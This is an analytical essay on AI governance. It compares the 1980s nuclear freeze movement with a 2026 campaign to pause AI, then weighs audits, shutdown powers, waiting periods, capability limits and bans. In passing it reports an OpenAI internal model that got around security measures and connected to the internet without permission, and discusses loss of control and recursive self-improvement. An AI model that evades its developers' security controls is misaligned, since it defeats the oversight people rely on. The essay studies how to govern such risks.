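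The House finally passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 to 149, but it was non-binding. Under a late amendment, any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Soon afterwards, Congress voted money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, as Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With*. In October the Senate set aside a similar proposal by 58 to 40, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*.

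Reagan publicly opposed the freeze campaign but also borrowed from it. He claimed that foreign agents had helped start it, but the FBI and CIA found no evidence of this. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed missile shield that offered voters another way to feel safe. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost 49 states. News coverage had already declined, and by the late 1980s the movement had faded.

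### Did it change arms policy?

The historians Wittner and Maar think the nuclear freeze movement helped change Ronald Reagan's policy. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. In April 1982, weeks after two senators announced a freeze resolution, he began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war, and he told protesters "I'm with you". In 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated an entire class of missiles, and deeper cuts followed.

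Other historians credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons, or Gorbachev. The change in Reagan's language is weak evidence against them, because Maar's documents show White House staff advising him to adopt the movement's words to weaken it. A private remark is harder to dismiss, because he had no audience to impress. In autumn 1983 Reagan told George Shultz, his secretary of state, that if "arms control remains an issue" he might visit the Soviet leader and suggest abolishing nuclear weapons altogether, which linked a change of policy to public pressure.

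Protesters may also have supplied part of the 1987 treaty. An American official told the activist Mary Kaldor that the government took its "zero option", a proposal to remove medium-range missiles from Europe, from protesters' banners, according to History News Network. Reagan made the proposal in 1981 partly to undercut those protesters, who were mostly European. The protests probably made him readier to negotiate, but there was no agreement until Gorbachev took power in 1985 and accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

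Critics thought the nuclear freeze itself was a bad idea. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of it as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) argued that Americans liked a freeze in principle but had always opposed agreements that would leave their country behind or trust the Soviet Union to police itself. An AI freeze today would preserve an American lead, so the objection to being left behind would now be China's. The objection to trusting a rival to police itself applies as much as it did in 1982.

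### The Irreplaceable campaign

Irreplaceable launched in August 2026 with veterans of climate groups. It called a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", with partners including a nurses' union and the Women's March. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* cites the 1982 march as proof that experts can be wrong about what is naive. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in the first week of December the group began a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws.

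The group's timetable resembles Forsberg's. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a year of recruiting, a year of building a coalition with unions, parents and churches, and a push to make AI unavoidable in the 2028 election. A new president and Congress would act in 2029, and binding rules would be in force by January 2030. The timetable may be politically realistic, but it's slow for people who fear an AI catastrophe within a few years, and Amodei worried in September about the next 6 to 12 months.

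Forsberg's main idea for the nuclear freeze was that both rivals would stop, whereas Aroneanu's argument for an AI pause is about Congress. If the pause campaign doesn't say what China would do, it invites the objection that the United States would be stopping alone, which Forsberg had designed the freeze to avoid.

Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* questions whether Irreplaceable is a grassroots movement. The group pays organisers $2,000 a week and doesn't name its donors, and one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Paying staff doesn't make a group's supporters insincere. But when the nuclear freeze's California campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, Maar describes local activists complaining that this left them without a network of people who could put pressure on Congress.

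### What six protest movements achieved

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) studied protests against technologies whose backers had commercial or strategic motives like those behind AI. He chose six groups of cases: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs and genetically modified crops. For each outcome, he estimated how many percentage points the protests had added to its probability.

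| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of Harvard's geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's unofficial moratorium on genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of Britain's geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
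| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison spent only two to five hours on each case, and he says he may have missed important factors. He wrongly writes that Italy never introduced nuclear power, when it ran four plants before closing them. He also picked cases in which protest might have worked, so the list can't show how often protest fails. He discloses that he had taken part in AI protests.

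Harrison's estimates are rough judgements, but they are still informative. He gives protest the most credit for stopping one university's experiment or changing one government's policy. He gives it at most 15 points for the two sets of international agreements, and an AI pause that included China would also be an international agreement. He also found that protesters don't always need a disaster. European opinion turned against genetically modified crops within about three years without one, though unrelated scares such as mad cow disease helped.

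None of these movements faced an industry as rich as AI is now. In 2023 Harrison noted that AI companies probably spent less on lobbying than oil companies did on climate policy. OpenAI was then worth about $30 billion and Anthropic about $5 billion, while he put the big oil companies' combined value at around $1 trillion. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia alone losing about that much value in a matter of days. Harrison's best counterexample is Germany, where activists prevailed even though longer reactor lifetimes would have earned energy companies about €73 billion. But those companies could sell other electricity, and he accepts that frontier AI has no obvious substitute.

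### Warning shots and expert agreement

A warning shot (an accident or near miss that changes how people see a technology's risks) can lead to a bill within days. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down a powerful system after an incident. At the end of November the bill was still in committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems offered to customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach that inspired the bill began in a test of an unreleased model, so the law might not have applied to it.

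A worse accident might win more support. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, told Shapira that they expect a deadly AI disaster to bring Trump and Xi together. Their example is a month-long power cut that kills two million people. Even then, they say, the United States couldn't confirm that China had stopped, because the technology for checking isn't ready.

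Fiction has also affected public opinion. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, in November 1983. *Freeze AI!*, an essay in The Nation that urges AI's opponents to copy the nuclear freeze campaign, reports that 24% of people told Gallup the next month that nuclear war was the country's most important problem, nearly four times the share in July. But the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner that September, so the film may not explain the whole increase. Maar thinks the shooting down of the airliner hurt the freeze campaign by deepening distrust of the Soviet government. An attack by a Chinese AI model could likewise increase fear of China more than fear of AI.

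Experts agree more about the danger than about what to do. thezvi thinks the July letter from AI companies' employees drew so many signatures partly because people could sign it without believing it was time to slow down. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates and religious leaders who met at the Vatican that month went further and urged governments to halt the AI arms race. Religious support would matter if it spread to ordinary congregations. Catholic bishops gave the nuclear freeze much of its moral authority, and Reagan's staff feared the bishops would cost him the Catholic vote.

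### Voters and parties

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Lau and colleagues report an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate, and Lau and colleagues see a mandate to act on AI.

The poll is good evidence that voters care, but poor evidence of what they want, because it asked about AI and data centres together. People oppose data centres for reasons such as electricity prices, so even someone who wants faster AI could have said yes. Gallup's question from 1983 is a harder test because people have to think of the problem themselves. Voters did get some real pauses on election day. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) reports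 that 40 local moratoriums on data centres passed. Each moratorium stops construction in only one place, so a company can build somewhere else.

Support for restraining AI crosses party lines, but support for a pause does so less. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, both backed the 2025 statement against superintelligence (Combs, 2026, *'Protect what's human'*). The advocacy group Public First Action, which is separate from the pollster Public First, is spending $15 million to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety, but they want to reduce the dangers while keeping American leadership, which falls far short of calling for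 a pause.

The nuclear freeze lost much of its appeal to Republicans once Democratic candidates adopted it. Randy Kehler, who led the first referendum campaign, later regretted the alliance with politicians who mostly wanted to express their dislike of Reagan. Irreplaceable could repeat the mistake, because many of its partners are progressive groups.

### Companies and China

Company support is stronger than it was in 2023. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Hours later Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A legal power to halt one dangerous model would bind competitors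 and give officials the authority to order a pause, though it is not itself a general pause.

The Chinese government has shown no sign of offering to match an American pause. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, but nothing they reportedly agreed would limit what either country develops. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, while the Chinese account said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

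A treaty would also need two thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if all 100 senators voted, so even a united Democratic party would need 11 Republicans. Jeremie Harris considers a treaty a non-starter for this reason. Trump and Xi could reach an informal understanding without the Senate, though a later president could drop it just as easily.

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, in the Washington Free Beacon, doubts that any treaty would work, arguing that American protection did more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop allies from building nuclear weapons. That may be true of the allies, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their own arsenals while they were enemies, which is closer to what a pause would require of the United States and China.

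### Why support could fade

The movement for a pause may peak before Congress can act. Maar quotes the historian E. P. Thompson's view that most social movements last about six years, and the nuclear freeze movement rose and fell in less time than that.

Trump could veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029. If every House member voted, an override would take 290 votes, about 30 more than the Democrats have, and not all Democrats want a pause. The nuclear freeze never had the two thirds needed to override Reagan's expected veto either. Its 278 House votes in 1983 were 65% of those cast.

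The new majority hasn't decided who will write AI laws. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, hasn't ruled out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the party leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position. Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal rules should override state ones.

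Economic dependence on AI is growing. The Associated Press reports that Trump sees the industry as driving the stock market, and he personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. Anthropic's record share sale in November gave many more investors a stake in its growth. Totoni and colleagues describe towns so short of tax revenue that they compete for data centres. A pause that lowered share prices or reduced local budgets would soon face opposition from people who had never thought about AI safety.

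Milder laws might also satisfy most people. Reagan drew support away from the nuclear freeze by offering something that sounded safer, and most American voters already prefer guardrails to a ban on more powerful AI. If Congress requires audits and incident reports in 2027, many voters may feel it has dealt with the problem. Voters who distrust both parties may expect symbolic votes from either, and they have some reason to, since the House supported both the freeze and the MX missile.

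### Signs to watch

| What to watch | A pause is becoming more likely if | A pause is becoming less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Bills in the new Congress | Republicans co-sponsor a bill that stops training | Congress passes audit rules and moves on |
| Committees | One panel takes charge of AI | Committee leaders keep blocking one another |
| Polls | Support for a pause holds up when guardrails are an option | Support still collapses when they are |
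| The 2028 campaign | Candidates in both parties' primaries back a pause | Only one party's candidates do |
| Companies | They lobby for a legal power to halt training | They praise it in essays and oppose the bills |
| The next serious incident | Governments respond with limits on development | Governments respond only with tighter security |
| The United States and China | They test inspections of each other's data centres | They issue more statements about human control |

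A resolution in favour of a pause would by itself be weak evidence of political support, even if it passed easily. Funding for inspectors would be stronger evidence, because legislators would be paying for something that only an enforced limit on AI requires.

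## What options remain if AI is not stopped?

People who reject a general halt to AI disagree about what to do instead. Some would let developers compete freely, while others would outlaw one kind of AI and allow the rest. Proposals between those positions would strengthen society's defences, develop protective technologies first, audit and license developers, rely on companies to delay voluntarily, or limit the pace of progress by law.

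One case can illustrate all of these options. Suppose a developer finishes training a model and finds, before releasing it, that the model can do most of the company's AI research. The company could start using it to build its successor the same day. Someone has to decide whether to allow that and what evidence to base the decision on.

### How close is such a model?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people wrote all of the company's code until 2023, then began using chatbots for short snippets, and that by 2026 coding agents were writing entire files. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In one internal test, Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic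 warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and that by April 2026 an unreleased model had made the code about 52 times as fast.

That test has a clear score, but researchers also have to choose what to try next, and the evidence that AI can do this is weaker. Anthropic found that its models chose a better next step than a human researcher 64% of the time, but it used 129 moments picked because the human's choice left room for improvement. The company also acknowledges that lines of code are a poor measure of output, and it doesn't show how much of the gains came from AI doing research rather than from more computing power, better data and human work.

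METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has provided better evidence, since it is an outside organisation. In November it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei says no model can yet build its successor without people, but one may be able to soon. In May his co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The model in the example has not quite reached that point, because people still do some of the research.

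### Unrestricted competition

The least restrictive option is to add no new rules for AI and rely on competition and existing law. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, comes close to this position. He considers loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but he thinks Anthropic exaggerates them far beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes him comparing government approval of new models to the DMV, where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects the wait for tests to delay new models while China wins the race.

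Supporters of relying on liability assume that people can repair any damage afterwards, and that the threat of lawsuits makes companies careful. The threat works less well as the possible damage grows. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for a tenth at most, so it has no financial reason to worry about the rest. The threat also gives it no reason to worry about a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but doesn't think liability is enough by itself. The commentator thezvi agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

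### Adaptation and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case against drastic measures in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially in risky settings such as hospitals, which would give societies time to adjust.

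Narayanan and Kapoor propose a policy of resilience, which means making society better at absorbing shocks that nobody can predict exactly. Governments would collect incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and strengthen defences that an attacker would have to get past. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders whether or not the customer used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

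They assume that little happens faster than institutions can respond. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) contrasts this view with one in which superintelligence arrives and spreads at unprecedented speed. The model in the example is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a developer can adopt its own model immediately. A hospital's caution does not slow research inside an AI company. They could reply that the research would still have to wait for experiments and real-world results. That is plausible, and METR's finding of a near-doubling fits it, since a model that writes most of the code has not made progress many times faster.

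Treating AI as a normal technology also doesn't settle whether governments should be able to stop it. Aircraft and medicines are normal technologies, and regulators can ground an airliner or withdraw a drug.

### Developing protective technologies first

In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means speeding up technologies that reduce the risk of a catastrophe and delaying those that increase it. The idea fits well with his later conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability, because even if they can't avoid a dangerous technology, they may be able to develop a defence against it first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted a version that concentrates on speeding up defences.

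Anthropic is doing some of this internally. Dozens of its engineers have moved from improving model capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal.

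The approach depends on people being able to tell protective work from dangerous work, and much AI research is both. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs the model, whether they want to fix the flaws or exploit them. Researchers who wanted safer AI helped develop training from human feedback, which also made chatbots good enough to sell. The developer in the example might let its new model do only safety research, but a study of why models fail at long tasks could help people control models or make them more capable.

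Speeding up protective work mostly takes money. Delaying dangerous work is harder, because someone has to stop a company from doing what it wants.

### Audits, licences and shutdown powers

A licence requires a company to get approval before it trains or uses a model. An audit checks what the company is doing, and a shutdown power lets officials intervene when something goes wrong. The two best-known American bills cover audits and shutdowns.

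Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to a Politico report described by Lau and colleagues, the new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, and disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models. It would override state AI laws only where they are weaker. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with shutdowns after an incident.

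On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline for a stronger law, with five principles. Three of them concern audits and licences:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company.
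- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like that of employees.

The rules on internal use would matter most in the example because the new model is not on sale. A law that applied only at release would not cover the model while it was building its successor. Neither would the AI Kill Switch Act, which is limited to systems offered to customers.

OpenAI also wants mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Until Congress acts, the company supports several California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors, according to OpenAI's *AI policy window*.

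All these options assume that somebody can measure how dangerous a model is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an earlier OpenAI proposal and finds that it described how federal law would override state law in far more detail than the tests, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. Policymakers would have to create most of these. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that judging models one at a time is bound to fail because scientists can't reliably determine what a model might do in future. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval.

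Companies might also satisfy the rules without becoming safer. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company could not get around. He says that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it follows in practice. Keeping two documents is not necessarily evasive; OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has a separate internal framework partly so that it can go beyond what the law requires. But an auditor who checks compliance with the legal document may learn little about how the company makes decisions. thezvi also says that companies, wanting to protect their trade secrets, have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

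Many industry critics object to the regulator itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies, which can afford the most lawyers, to write the rules and shut out everyone else. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks this is less likely with AI, because industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly.

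A more specific dispute concerns which developers the rules would cover. Sacks objects to a draft bill that would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his concern that the rules would burden smaller developers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) includes the claim that Anthropic circulated the draft, and notes that California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. Amodei says he wants the law to cover only frontier companies, which is hard to reconcile with such a low threshold.

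The threshold would look less strange in a few years. If the computation needed for an equally capable model keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as the MIRI treaty assumes, developers could match today's leading models with 10²⁵ operations in about four years. But the leading models would presumably be more capable by then, and the rule would cover many companies far behind them.

### Delays that companies choose

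A company can also hold back without a law requiring it to. In September, David Sacks said that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Both leading American developers have since slowed down to some extent.

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an internal model got around security measures and connected to the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

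Besides its six-week training delay, Anthropic has postponed the full use of one frontier model inside the company and paused the general release of new ones until it gets better at detecting misuse. The training delay doesn't cover smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

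Anthropic has also adopted a rule for the case in the example. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei thinks 14 days is long enough to prevent the fastest version of the loop, in which a new model starts improving the next one as soon as its training ends.

Amodei expects other companies to copy good practices, partly because they compete for staff. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi likes the effect on hiring but objects that Anthropic's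 racing pushes its rivals to race too. He argues that Anthropic could still set an example from second place.

The main weakness of a voluntary delay is that rivals may use it to catch up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. One of its executives, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Outsiders also can't easily tell why a company delayed. Some critics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and then described the delay as restraint. The public has no way to check this, though evaluators inside the company might be able to.

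### Limits on pace

Amodei wants Congress to turn the 14-day experiment into a legal requirement. His fourth principle would make every frontier developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait, and the rule would probably include narrow exceptions for safety work. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

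A waiting period might delay superintelligence by less than it seems. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because a developer can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait. Amodei said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, each wait would have to last nearly six months to gain one year. The forecast assumes that AI will speed up research rapidly, so these numbers could be far off, but the reason the delays are short doesn't depend on the forecast's details.

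Others think the proposal would slow AI development too little. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would reach the level of ability that worries him. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if nobody did any useful work during them. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says nothing in the plan would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is now.

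Amodei's fifth principle would limit capability as well as time. A company could not train or use a model above a certain level of capability unless its safety measures had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. He would have an agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, set the levels, and he proposes no figures himself, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But officials can't test a model before it exists, so to block its training they would have to rely on a forecast of what it will be able to do.

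OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's proposal. In it, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They think people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its designers had given it exactly the right goals. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first, they would have to show that people can reliably monitor what the model is doing.

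| | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What it would limit | How soon a new model can help build the next one, and how capable a model can be without matching safeguards | How far AI can exceed people, and progress past each threshold without safeguards |
| Measure | Days since training, and thresholds chosen by an agency | Perplexity and other tests |
| Who would enforce it | A federal agency | Not specified |
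| What the company has already done | Adopted a 14-day wait and delayed its next model | Paused training in September and decided to publish its perplexity results |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers give the model a passage and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. For N pieces, the formula is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

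A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives each a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, and OpenAI calls the measure the closest thing to a model's IQ.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. One reason is that they divide text into different pieces. Suppose one model splits a word into two pieces and gives each a probability of one half, while another treats it as a single piece and gives it one quarter. Both give the whole word a probability of one quarter, but their perplexities are 2 and 4. Using the same test text and the same way of counting would solve this.

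Even a standard test of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would not show how far the model exceeds people. Language models overtook humans at predicting text years ago, long before anyone thought of them as superintelligent. Regulators would still need other tests to decide which level of perplexity is too dangerous. Altman calls the proposed limit a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). OpenAI has not explained what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

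### A ban that keeps narrower tools

The most restrictive option short of a general halt is a category ban. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued for one in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He is most worried about systems that combine high intelligence, the ability to do many kinds of work, and the ability to act without supervision. He would allow a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is highly capable but only at one task, and a self-driving car, which acts by itself but can only drive.

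He would enforce the ban partly by capping computing power at about 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. The training cap is close to what Sacks says today's leading models use, and the running cap is roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do. Developers would also face strict liability for systems that combine all three features, and safety rules would get tougher as systems became more capable. The Sanders–Casar bill has a similar aim but relies on a new federal department and prison sentences.

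Aguirre assumes that people can get most of AI's benefits from tools. That may be true of medicine, where a specialised system can be very useful, but it is less clear for office work, where customers pay for AI that can handle many kinds of task without help.

It is also hard to keep a tool from becoming an agent, because developers can make a general model that answers questions act on its own by adding fairly simple software. Narrow systems aren't always safer, either. A system that could only do AI research would be narrow in one sense, but it might be the most dangerous tool a company could build, because its work could lead directly to the systems that Aguirre wants to ban. His caps on computing power would help with this problem as long as training methods didn't improve too much.

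### Who decides about the new model?

The developer knows about its model before anyone else, and under some of the options nobody else would have to find out.

| Option | Who decides whether the model works on its successor | Evidence | Who else could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted competition | The company | Its own tests, which it can keep secret | Nobody, until a court finds that it has caused harm |
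| Adaptation and resilience | The company | Its own tests, and reports of incidents elsewhere | Existing regulators, after harm |
| Protective technologies first | The company, or a government that restricts dangerous research | A judgement about which projects are protective | The government, if it has that power |
| Audits, licences and shutdown powers | The company proposes and an agency approves | Risk reports, outside tests and embedded evaluators | The agency |
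| Voluntary delay | The company | Its own safety review | Nobody |
| Limits on pace | An agency sets the wait and the thresholds | The date training ended, test scores and safeguards | The agency |
| Category ban | Legislators in advance, then a regulator | Whether the model fits the legal definition | The regulator and the courts |

The evidence in the example would probably be ambiguous. The company might say that its staff still choose every research question, while an evaluator might say that the staff approve whatever the model suggests. With no new rules, the evaluator would have to persuade the company or prove in court that somebody had suffered harm. Under OpenAI's thresholds, the company would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough. A government's choice of option therefore affects who wins when the evidence is unclear.

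A waiting period avoids much of this argument, because an inspector can check a date more easily than a model's abilities. But a company could use an unfinished version of the model before training officially ended. It could also release a series of small improvements and claim that none of them was "significantly more capable" than the last. An agency would need access to the company's computers to detect either practice.

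After a wait of 14 or 90 days, the company would still have to decide whether the model should start work. The wait would be useful if evaluators could learn something during it that changed the decision, and if they or the agency could then say no.

### The power to stop one project

Unrestricted competition, resilience, voluntary delays and paying for protective research don't require officials to have new power to stop an AI project. Delaying dangerous research, licensing developers, limiting their pace and banning a category of AI do, because some company will eventually want to do what the rules forbid. Without that power, a failed audit only informs the public of the danger, and a limit on pace is voluntary.

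Amodei calls a general pause infeasible, but he wants the government to be able to block the training of a particular model. These positions are compatible because stopping one project takes much less power than stopping a whole industry. A national government can block a project under its own laws, and only a few companies are at the frontier. He argues that the rules must be mandatory, as they are for aircraft and medicines, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

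Limits on AI are harder to enforce when a project is in another country. Hot Air objects that Amodei's proposed law would bind only American companies, and that no Chinese company would admit Western auditors. In September, 33 researchers from ByteDance and other Chinese institutions published a five-stage plan for reaching recursive self-improvement. Amodei proposes combining the limits with tighter controls on chips and on China's use of foreign data centres. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If they are right, the United States could slow down for a while without an agreement with China. A longer slowdown would depend on China slowing down too, and the two governments would then face most of the verification problems of a pause.

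In one respect, a slowdown is harder to verify than a halt. Inspectors can see whether a data centre is switched off. If it is running, they have to find out whether a model is answering customers' questions, doing safety research or improving its successor, and the last two may look almost the same. Under the MIRI draft treaty, operators would have to switch off the chips if inspectors couldn't tell how they were being used, so enforcing even a limit on how people use AI may sometimes require a complete stop.

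In 2023 OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime". Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment. A company relying on its rivals to keep that commitment would need a way to check on them. OpenAI complains that it already has to make important safety decisions without knowing what standards other laboratories follow.
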